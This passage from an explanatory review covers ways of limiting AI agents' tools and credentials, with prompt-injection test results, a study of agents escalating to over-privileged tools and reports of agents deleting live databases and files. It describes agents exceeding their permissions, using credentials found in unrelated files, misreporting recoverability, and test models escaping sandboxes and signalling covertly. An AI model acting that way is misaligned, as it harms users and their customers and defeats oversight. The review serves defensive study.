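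Even so, the perfect completion rate is a best case. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, the tool descriptions and the correct paths, so the gate always had accurate information about how to reach the goal. An operator with real tools would have to write those descriptions, and an error in them could hide a tool the agent needs or expose one it should not have.

They also ran the 80 harder tasks with seven language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon. When the agent saw the next tool on the shortest path, 25% of the injections led to a risky call. With gating, none did, and every model finished all the tasks that required authorization. The models processed about 17% more text with gating, because some tasks took an extra step.

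The 25% rate was the same for all seven models and equals the share of the 80 tasks that had a risky shortcut. Models of such different sizes would be unlikely to be fooled at exactly the same rate if they had much choice, so the figure probably reflects which tools the filter showed them and is weak evidence of how well they resist injection.

The gate's protection depends on where it gets the facts that authorize an action. When Iyer and Babu let injected text forge those facts, the injections' success rate rose from zero to 25%, the same as with no gate. If the consultant's survey agent accepted a line in a client's log file as proof of approval, an attacker could open the gate by writing that line.

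### Withholding functions on independent tasks

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) came closer to testing removal on tasks that other people had written. Alhindi ran agents on seL4, a small operating-system kernel built on object capabilities, and gave each agent capabilities only for the functions its task needed. The kernel blocked every other call. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, Alhindi ran each of AgentDojo's 37 banking and messaging tasks and their 249 attack cases three times.

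Attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent had access to every function and in 7% when it had access to only the necessary ones. Without an attack, the share of completed tasks fell from 68% to 58% with the restricted set. Chance could explain that difference, but with only 37 tasks, the test could also miss a real ten-point loss. The model still saw the full list of functions, and a task could fail when the model tried one that the kernel refused. Removing the functions the agent couldn't use from the list might reduce the loss.

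Every successful attack used functions the task needed. About half sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. When Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call an attack required, 67 of 248 attacks still succeeded. As in the Davos case, withholding other functions cannot stop these attacks.

Alhindi took the list of necessary functions from AgentDojo's own solutions and called this a best case. A developer who has to choose which functions to grant before knowing the task would probably grant more.

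In a second experiment, Alhindi removed the text that carries the injection. A team of agents paid a small firm's suppliers. One agent read the suppliers' emails, and others checked invoices, approved payments and made them. No single agent could do all three of reading strangers' text, seeing private data and taking action, but the team could, because its agents passed messages to one another. Levy and colleagues had found the same danger in combining Safe-Tcl policies. In 7 of 40 runs, a note hidden in an email led the team to change a supplier's bank account details. Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 further runs, no account details changed. The new team could not act on anything else a supplier wrote, which matters little for routine invoices but would make the design useless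 for answering customers' letters.

Tests of the older tool filter differ on how much it reduces the work agents complete. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's published results for 76 tasks and found no reduction. *NOMOS* (2026) used a different selection of tasks and found a loss of 20.8 percentage points because the filter removed tools that the tasks needed. The loss evidently depends on how well a model guesses what a task will require.

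### Limits on arguments and plans

Some systems, such as Progent, leave a tool in place but restrict what the agent can do with it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes new rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the rules allow Slack posts only to that account. One of the recent emails contains an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails.

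A separate program checks whether each proposed rule change would widen the agent's powers. Narrower rules take effect immediately, while wider ones need approval from a person or an automatic setting. In AgentDojo, only 6% of changes needed approval. Even when the system approved every change automatically, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the number of completed tasks changed little. With a careful human reviewer, attack success fell to zero. Shi and colleagues argued that a filter on whole tools does worse because it must either block a useful tool or allow everything the tool can do.

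CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) fixes the agent's plan before any outside text can influence it. A language model writes the plan from the user's request alone. A separate program carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of data came from, so it can refuse a payment if the recipient's name came from an email.

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in later tests, but it also kept agents from completing many of their tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports the same pattern with GPT-4o mini, which completed 30% of tasks with CaMeL and 64% without it. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL halved task completion for two of three models. The third, Llama-3.3-70B, lost only three percentage points, but it had completed just 30% of tasks without CaMeL.

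These comparisons come from researchers promoting rival systems, and earlier accounts of CaMeL were more favorable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) described its usefulness on AgentDojo as still high. A restriction's effect on completed tasks can also vary with the model. *DRIFT* (2025) tested another system that plans ahead and found effects ranging from a loss of six points with GPT-4o mini to a gain of one point with GPT-4o.

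### Open-ended tasks

AgentDojo makes planning look easier than it usually is. Li and colleagues pointed out that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. An agent asked to pay a named bill, for example, can tell from the request that it will read one file and send one payment. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow helpful instructions it finds as it works, such as a message on a checkout page telling it to log in. These tasks took about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's.

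Systems that rely on an initial plan, including CaMeL and the tool filter, were much less useful on these tasks. Progent also did badly, because it is harder to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools. The consultant's survey is more like paying a bill than like these tasks, since its steps are the same every time.

Hempel and colleagues tried to avoid the loss by delaying decisions. Their system, Kairos, allows an action if its details come from a source the operator trusts. As a guard, it holds a doubtful action, such as a change to a file, in a temporary copy while the agent continues. A language model or a person then decides whether to make the action final. When they changed Kairos to refuse every doubtful action immediately, completed tasks fell by half and attack success hardly changed. On open-ended tasks under attack, however, an agent using Kairos completed 37% of the work,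 compared with 56% for an unprotected agent, because later steps sometimes needed the result of an action that was still on hold.

The table compares the main results. Each cell gives the figure without the restriction, then with it.

| Restriction | Source | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating, λ = 2, on its designers' own tasks | Iyer and Babu | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
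| Tool filter | *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* | 45.7% → 6.5% | 67.1% → 69.7% |
| Tool filter | *NOMOS* | 46.5% → 11.8% | 79.2% → 58.3% |
| Only the functions the task needs | Alhindi | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |
| Progent | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% → 11.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| CaMeL | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% → 0.2% | 82.7% → 38.0% |
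| Kairos | Hempel and colleagues | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| Progent, on open-ended tasks | Hempel and colleagues, from AgentDyn | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |

The rows come from different models and selections of tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

Whether a loss is worth bearing depends on how often attacks occur and how much they cost. Let *q* be the share of tasks that contain an attack, *H* the cost of a successful attack and *B* the value of a completed task. If a restriction lowers attack success by *a* and completion by *u*, it is worthwhile when

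*q* × *a* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *u* × *B*

leaving aside any work lost in the tasks that contain an attack. Suppose that one task in 100 contains an attack. On the figures in the table, a successful attack would have to cost about 13 times the value of a completed task to justify Progent on AgentDojo's tasks, 24 times to justify Alhindi's limits and 95 times to justify CaMeL. If a survey is worth $500 and an attack costs the client $20,000, the ratio is 40, enough for Progent or Alhindi's limits but not for CaMeL. The survey agent would probably lose less work than these averages suggest, because its developer knows in advance which functions it needs.

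### Agents that choose broader tools than they need

An agent can also misuse a dangerous tool without being attacked. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents choose a powerful tool when a narrower one would do. Its test set, ToolPrivBench, has 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, education and health care. Each scenario offers three narrow tools and three broader ones, which might have administrator access or skip an approval step. Any of the six can complete the task. The narrow tools return a temporary error on the first call and work on the second.

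In one scenario, a user asks an agent to enroll a student in a biology course. The agent tries a narrow enrollment tool, which returns a message to retry because the service is briefly unavailable. Instead, the agent calls an administrator's tool that forces the enrollment through and bypasses the usual checks. It had not tried either of the other two narrow tools.

Six of the eleven models used a broader tool in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failed calls made models more likely to use a broader tool. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a broad tool in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. A survey agent with both a directory-listing tool and an administrator's command line might likewise switch to the command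 line when a listing times out.

Yang and colleagues tried several remedies. Ordinary safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, was unreliable. It lowered the rate from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% in another, though both models became much better at refusing such requests. The models did better with written instructions to prefer narrow tools and retry them before using broader ones, but the instructions helped less after failed calls.

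Training aimed at this behavior worked better. It began with 1,994 examples of careful tool choice and continued with simulated tasks. The reward was 1 for finishing with narrow tools alone, 0.3 for using a broad tool after trying all the narrow ones, and −1 for using it sooner, with small adjustments for length and efficiency. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. Two smaller Qwen models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. All three kept at least 95% of their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use. But in both the simulated tasks and the test, tools failed on the first call and worked on the second, so the models may do less well when tools fail in other ways.

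Withholding the three broad tools would have reduced their use to zero for every model, while the best of the trained models still used one in almost a fifth of scenarios. ToolPrivBench cannot show how many tasks would go unfinished without them, because Yang and colleagues discarded every scenario in which a narrow tool was not enough. On a real server, a narrow tool may stay broken all day, and an agent with no other tool would have to leave the job unfinished.

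### What simulated tools cannot show

In these tests, nearly every agent action is a separate, named function, so a researcher can remove deletion by removing one item from a list. Many working agents can also run commands or scripts. Hempel and colleagues noted that the existing test sets represent every action as a named call and that none includes an attack made of individually legitimate steps. The results probably overstate how much an operator gains by withholding a single tool from an agent that can run commands.

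The tests also provide little evidence of how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Researchers put an attack into every attack case, so a success rate of 48% is not the chance that an agent will do damage on a given day. The rates also count a stray email the same as an emptied bank account. An operator still has to estimate the frequency and severity of accidents from other evidence.

How much a guard helps also depends on the model. Shi and colleagues found that attacks on an unprotected agent succeeded 39.9% of the time with GPT-4o but only 6.8% with Claude Sonnet 4, which left fewer attacks for Progent to prevent. Most of the tests used fixed injections, but an attacker who knows about a guard can rewrite an injection to get past it. When an automated attacker did this against Kairos, 8.8% of attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded.

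Finally, the simulations leave out much of what users do. In Hempel and colleagues' comparison, nobody could approve a blocked action, which made the stricter systems look less useful than they might be in an office. Nobody could switch off a restriction either, which may have made all the systems look safer.

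## Reports of agents that deleted files and databases

The agents in published accident reports usually had something the simulated agents lacked, such as a command line, a stored password or access to data a business was using. The table lists answers to the same questions for five losses reported between July 2025 and October 2026.

| Loss | Task | Did the task need deletion? | Source of the authority | What came back |
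|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit user's contacts, July 2025 | Build a web app, with all changes on hold | No | The platform connected the agent to the live database | The data |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | Routine work on a test system | No | An access token in an unrelated file | The data, after about two days |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Rework pages and repair the database | Not for the command that did the damage | The developer connected the agent to the live database | Most of the content |
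| Stock-options project, September 2026 | Refresh a copy of the project | Yes, to clear out the old copy | The agent could run its own scripts on the developer's computer | No recovery reported |
| Swedish television series, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Disputed; the broadcaster blames a person | The raw footage but not the edit |

### Tasks that needed no deletion

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a web app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs code for its users. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a blog post that quotes the magazine Fast Company. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which meant that nothing should change, but the freeze was only an instruction and the agent was still connected to the live database.

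The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data by rolling back the database. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered it manually, though Fast Company credited Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said in a post quoted by The Stack that users could restore a whole project from backups with one click. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, explained that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin asked the agent why it had deleted the data, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model generates such an explanation after the event, and this one may have been wrong about its reasons, as it was about the backups.

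According to NDTV, Masad wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and that Replit had started to separate development databases from live ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically". This designs out the hazard to live data, because an agent working on new features no longer has a connection to the database that customers use. The agent can still wipe the development copy. The separation also makes development less convenient, since finished changes now need a separate step to reach the live database. Replit also improved its restore function and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

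PocketOS is a small company that sells software to car rental firms for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On April 24, 2026, Crane was using the agent in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

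Published reports disagree about which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrote that the agent had found an AWS key, which gives access to an account with Amazon's cloud service. Crane wrote that the agent had instead found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task, and that PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway's own report, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the token was Railway's and was stored on the user's machine. The token had the widest scope Railway offers, covering everything in the account.

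Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was to blame for the token's wide scope. Crane complained that every Railway token could do everything and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Most of the ones Abdelwahab listed limit which projects a program can reach, rather than what it can do there. A token for a single project might still have let the agent delete that project's live volume, even though PocketOS needed the token only for domain names.

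PocketOS had two sets of written rules as safeguards, one from Cursor and one that Crane's company had added for the project. The agent later quoted a rule against running destructive commands that the user had not requested. Crane concluded that such rules "are advisory, not enforcing". Railway had a stronger safeguard, but it covered only deletions made through its website. Customers had 48 hours to undo those, whereas a request sent through Railway's programming interface, or API, deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab explained that automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any authenticated request, but a language-model agent may send one that nobody planned.

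The API's documentation warned that deletion was permanent. A Railway employee cited that warning in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume another customer lost on April 13. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved, but it shows that the lack of an undo could hurt customers even without an agent.

The PocketOS deletion most hurt car rental firms and their customers, who had not chosen the agent. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway's ordinary backups seemed to have disappeared with the volume, but the company also kept disaster backups elsewhere. On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. Railway's chief executive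 told ABC News that his team had restored it within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups as well. Abdelwahab wrote that "this issue can't happen moving forward". The delay guards against the hazard but doesn't remove it, because an agent with the same token can still delete a volume if nobody notices for two days. It also doesn't protect against commands that erase data inside the database. In the support thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had run such a command asked Railway for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. Railway answered that the two situations were very different, because its safeguards were for deleted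 volumes. An agent with the database password could cause the same loss.

Railway also recommends that agents connect through a separate service with a fixed list of tools and short-lived tokens that are not stored on disk. Abdelwahab wrote that an agent using this service cannot "go rogue", but an agent that also has a command line could still find an older token in a file and send requests to the API directly.

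PocketOS could have removed the hazard without losing anything it needed. The agent did not need the token for its task, and the person who managed the domains did not need it to delete volumes. The consultant's survey agent would pose the same danger because it reads settings files, where administrators often leave passwords. Withholding its delete tool would not be enough to prevent deletions if it could use a password from such a file.

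A less publicized case also involved a task that needed no deletion. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity agent described asking it to find out why administrators could not get into an app. The user stopped a command that seemed to have failed and found the database empty. The agent said it had tried to reset the administrator's password, which normally means changing one record, and had deleted every table in the process. The user had only a few active clients and planned to recover their information by hand.

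### A comparison that emptied a database

In late July 2026, a developer asked an agent running Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages of a personal website. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported that the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted on Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure and content.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases, and ran a command called *migrate diff*, which compares two versions of a structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved history of changes. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated history. Users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software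 tools were lost. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, no longer existed because they were not in the old history.

An allowlist of command names would probably have let this command through, since comparing two structures sounds harmless. The only safeguard was a warning in Prisma's documentation not to enter the same address for both databases, because users might lose all their data. The program did not ask for confirmation before it emptied the shadow database, since it was supposed to do that on every run.

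The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, records that the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The site was a hobby, and some of its data had survived in backups and elsewhere.

Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of Prisma removes the shadow database and the command for resetting a database, and instead verifies every step of a change. Removing the shadow database protects people as well as agents, because neither can enter the wrong address for it. The announcement also promotes a new product, and it will take time to learn whether users miss the old functions.

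Removing the hazard from the agent's account would have been harder for this developer. A read-only account would have prevented the wipe but also the repairs. The developer also could not easily have allowed structural changes while forbidding the deletion of tables. In PostgreSQL, the database system that Supabase uses, changing a table's structure requires its owner's rights, which always include the right to delete it. The practical solution would have been to let the agent work on a copy and have the developer apply the finished changes, which takes more time but keeps the agent away from the live data.

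### Tasks that needed some deletion

In September 2026, a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a Windows computer to repair software that analyzes historical stock option prices. One task was to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project that the developer used for testing. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first (Antipov, 2026, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*).

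The old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed the junctions and deleted the files they led to, leaving the junctions themselves in place. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. By the developer's count, only 7,332 of them belonged to the old copy, which the script was meant to delete, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a program that records earlier versions of files, kept the project's history. The developer had no current copy on another computer. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described the file history as unrecoverable.

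A junction leads to the folder that holds the only copy of a file, so it does not protect the file from deletion the way a hard link does on Unix. A junction could also defeat a simple guard that allowed deletions only at paths beginning with the mirror's folder. The script's deletions would have passed, because each path began in that folder before crossing a junction. To block them, the guard would have had to work out where each file really was.

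Claude Code has a sandbox that can restrict which files its commands reach, but Antipov noted that on Windows it works only with WSL2, an additional Linux component. The agent could also have built the new mirror in an empty folder and left the old one for the developer to delete. This would have temporarily used more disk space, but the agent would not have had to delete anything.

Two other users described similar accidents in online forums. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user told OpenAI's Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder, and it began deleting the contents of the main drive. The user noticed only when Windows blocked some of the deletions and error messages appeared. By then Codex had deleted about 700 gigabytes. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a user asked Cursor to clear temporary files left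 over from building an app. Its commands deleted whole folders, including personal ones outside the project.

Both agents had to delete something to do their jobs, but a cleanup program restricted to the right folder would have been enough. A holding area for deleted files would also have helped, but it doesn't free disk space until someone empties it. For temporary files that a computer can regenerate, a narrow program that deletes immediately is probably more useful. A holding area is worth the delay for the user's own documents.

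### A disputed loss and a break-in

On October 14, 2026, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* reported that a finished season of a Swedish reality show had disappeared weeks before its premiere, along with hundreds of days of work. The newspaper Aftonbladet had written that the production company, Mastiff, gave an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the edited episodes of *The Challenge Sverige*. The story spread under headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

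The Swedish broadcaster TV4 denied that AI had deleted a season of its reality series. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation blamed human error and found no AI involvement. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again, and TV4 postponed it until 2027. Outsiders cannot verify TV4's explanation without a published account of what happened on the server. If TV4 is right, preventing agents from deleting files would not have saved the season, because a person could also delete it.

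Agents can also do harm on a remote host without deleting anything. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models broke into real systems at three organizations during security tests. A ban on deletion would not have prevented any of these break-ins.

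### Limits of accident reports

People publish accidents that make good stories. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* put both the 48,000 files and the 103 seconds in its headline. An agent that deletes one unimportant file is unlikely to make the news, and so is one whose deletion fails because its account lacks permission. The reports therefore describe many guards that failed and almost none that worked, which makes guards look less effective than they are. They also leave out cases where a hazard was successfully removed, because there was no accident to report.

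Many of the accounts give only one party's version of events. TechRadar noted that the developer's original post about the 48,000 files is no longer on Reddit, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of the scale of the loss. Crane wrote after contacting lawyers and while customers were without their data, and Railway was defending its product. The evidence is strongest where the opposing parties agree, as Crane and Railway do about the token.

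Early reports can also exaggerate the damage. Crane's post described three months of reservations as gone, but Railway restored them the next day. Lemkin's agent also wrongly ruled out a recovery. An engineer who relied on the first headlines would overestimate how severe such accidents usually are. Still, even a temporary loss left rental firms without bookings on a Saturday morning.

None of the reports gives a rate of accidents per task, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed with similar access. Five accidents in 10,000 such tasks would be a rate of one in 2,000, while five in 10 million would be one in 2 million. The earlier comparison included a case with a $20,000 loss, $50 for each deletion by hand and no guard. In that case, at the higher rate, removing the agent's ability to delete is cheaper if clients want fewer than 2,000 deletions in 10,000 visits. At the lower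 rate, it is cheaper only if they want fewer than two. The rate therefore matters a great deal for an agent that clears out old files, but hardly at all for the survey agent, whose clients want no deletions.

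## How agents in use are restricted, and what it costs their users

Accident reports omit tasks in which nothing went wrong. Companies that make agents can see some of this ordinary use, and since late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor have published figures on how often users approve an agent's requests and how often an automatic reviewer intervenes. They have also described which abilities they withhold from agents entirely. All three sell agents, so they have an interest in showing that restrictions work and inconvenience users little, though some of their most useful evidence comes from accounts of their own failures.

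### Read-only folders and withheld credentials

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, acts on files in a folder that the user selects. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists three settings for such a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The no-delete setting is close to what Wobbrock recommended for a mobile agent in 1998, but an agent with this setting could probably still overwrite a contract with a blank page. The setting also makes tidying up harder, because an agent could merge five drafts into one document but the user would have to delete the drafts. The read-only setting would prevent the survey agent from deleting or overwriting files.

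Anthropic warns that a program enforcing such a limit must find out where a link leads before checking whether the agent may go there. Otherwise a link could take the agent outside the permitted folder, as the Windows junctions did.

A company can also give an agent read-only access to a database. Anthropic observes that the company can deploy such an agent far more widely than one that can write to live data. The agent can do less in each place, but the company can use it in more places, a benefit that a count of unfinished tasks would leave out.

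Another approach is to keep passwords away from the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how this works in the web version of Claude Code, which runs on Anthropic's servers and sends finished code to GitHub, a site where programmers store it:

1. The agent holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy, a separate program that relays its requests.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the code is going to the branch, or line of development, that the user chose.
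3. If the request passes, the proxy attaches the real GitHub credential and forwards it.

An attacker who takes control of the agent cannot steal the GitHub credential, because the proxy holds it and the agent never does. But a mistake in the proxy's checks could let the attacker trick the proxy into misusing the credential (a "confused deputy" attack).

Withholding credentials matters because agents go looking for them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it had found. Withholding credentials also means extra setup and some interruptions for users. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), requests for missing credentials or access accounted for 12% of the times Claude Code stopped work on its own.

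### What a sandbox closes off

Claude Code has an optional sandbox for use on a user's own computer. Commands inside it can change files only in the project folder and can reach the internet only through a proxy that permits approved sites. The operating system applies these limits to every program that a command starts, so giving a destructive program a harmless name would not get around them. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both limits, because an agent under an attacker's control could send private keys to a stranger if its network access were not limited, or alter the system and escape if its file access were not.

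Anthropic's employees saw 84% fewer permission prompts when they used the sandbox. This restriction made the agent more convenient to use, because nobody needs to approve a command that cannot reach anything important.

The sandbox does not prevent deletion inside the project folder. It also would not protect the consultant's client, because the client's server would have to be on the approved list.

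Anthropic's Cowork had a similar gap. It must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so they were on the approved list. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any key other than the one it had issued for the session, and now advises developers to treat approving a site as permission for everything an agent can do there.

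A test in February 2026 shows why such limits are worth having despite their gaps. A researcher at Anthropic persuaded a colleague to paste a prompt into Claude Code that looked like routine setup work but included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so Claude had no obvious reason to refuse it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections could have stopped the theft.

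Sandboxes also take away some legitimate abilities. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent should do, and a task that needs the wider network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Cowork at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, so no part of it could grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable and could not help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the part that talks to the user outside the virtual machine and kept the agent's commands inside. Companies also complained that the virtual machine hid the agent from the security software they use to monitor their computers. Claude's chat website offers the tightest isolation, a temporary container that disappears after the session, but code running there cannot access the user's files.

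OpenAI sells a more drastic restriction, Lockdown Mode, which is meant to prevent data theft. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off Deep Research and Agent Mode, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI’s Lockdown Mode is trying to solve the problem that it created* (2026). A user who turns it on gives up most of what makes the product an agent, yet CSO Online judged that it reduces leaks only slightly.

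### Training without live internet access

OpenAI has also withdrawn a capability from its own unreleased models. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, models that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the models could reach the internet through an internal service that fetched software packages. They also wrote files there to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the models had the authority to use the internet but not the permission.

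OpenAI responded by pausing research jobs in which a model could run code or use online tools, and then decided job by job which could resume. On September 20 a second model, working on a search exercise, got out by sending questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured DNS server (a computer that translates web names into addresses). OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half hours to stop the job. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

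OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access. They search and browse a stored copy of the web instead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. Models can still practice finding and reading pages this way, but a stored copy is presumably a poor substitute for pages that respond to visitors, such as a shop's checkout. Anthropic similarly cut live internet access from its internal evaluations on October 9.

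OpenAI checked the new arrangement by having its strongest models attack it. Some escaped from their virtual machines by combining several software flaws. Others signaled between separate machines through the timing of shared hardware, the kind of leak that Levy and colleagues had worried about in Safe-Tcl. OpenAI fixed what it found and said the agents had discovered no easy way out that its monitors would miss. It expects future models to find more flaws, and full isolation is not yet possible because the tests need some outside connections. OpenAI has therefore not designed out the hazard in the strict sense, although a model now has to defeat several barriers to reach the internet.

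For this reason OpenAI also keeps guards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining isolation with monitoring and other safeguards. A central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and output also stops if the central system fails. The delay arises because the computers briefly store the result of an earlier permission check, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted in 1975. In the September case, a faster switch would have saved little time, because most of the time passed between the alert and the decision to stop.

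OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the restrictions came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. These costs and delays fall on the developer. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model for everyday work, the company gives the model access to the internet, internal messages, source code and internal systems, and relies more on its training and on monitoring. One reason for treating research differently, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, is that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

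### Guards for work that consists of deletion

Removing an agent's ability to delete data doesn't help when its job requires deletion, such as clearing full disks, merging duplicate customer records or moving a database to a new structure. A company may also be breaking the law if it keeps personal records after a valid request to erase them.

Guards can also protect against more than one agent. Taking away one agent's ability to delete files protects them only from that agent, while Railway's 48-hour delay also protects customers from tired administrators, faulty scripts and agents made by other companies. If an office can lose files in many ways, a good undo that covers all of them may prevent more harm than completely removing one.

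The simplest of these guards is a copy or snapshot, which records the state of a disk or database before the agent changes it, but it starts to go out of date immediately. Suppose an online shop takes 50 orders an hour and its staff notice six hours after a database migration that the agent has ruined a table. Restoring the snapshot would bring back the table but lose 300 orders, unless the shop had recorded them somewhere else. The agent's credentials must also not let it delete the copy, a danger that the PocketOS accident exposed.

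Delayed deletion avoids the problem of stale copies because the original file stays recoverable, but it takes up storage. If an agent deletes *d* gigabytes a day and the host keeps deleted files for *T* days, the host always holds about *d* × *T* gigabytes of unwanted data. At 100 gigabytes a day, a two-day delay takes up 200 gigabytes and a 30-day delay takes up 3,000. Most servers therefore have room for a short delay, but it only helps if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends.

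Changes to source code are easy to undo because programmers use version control, which records earlier versions of each file. Claude Code's automatic approval mode lets the agent edit files in the project folder without review, partly because the user can inspect and reverse the edits later. However, version control can restore only what a programmer has already recorded, and the record itself may be in the folder that an agent damages. Some actions outside the code cannot be undone at all, such as sending an email that a customer has already read.

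Spending and time limits cap losses without requiring anyone to judge each action. If an agent can spend at most $100 a day and its user checks the account once a week, a runaway agent can waste up to $700. Such limits work best on harm that builds up gradually and are weak against deletion, which is fast. The PocketOS volume was deleted in nine seconds, so even OpenAI's 35-second stop would have come too late.

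### What the published figures count

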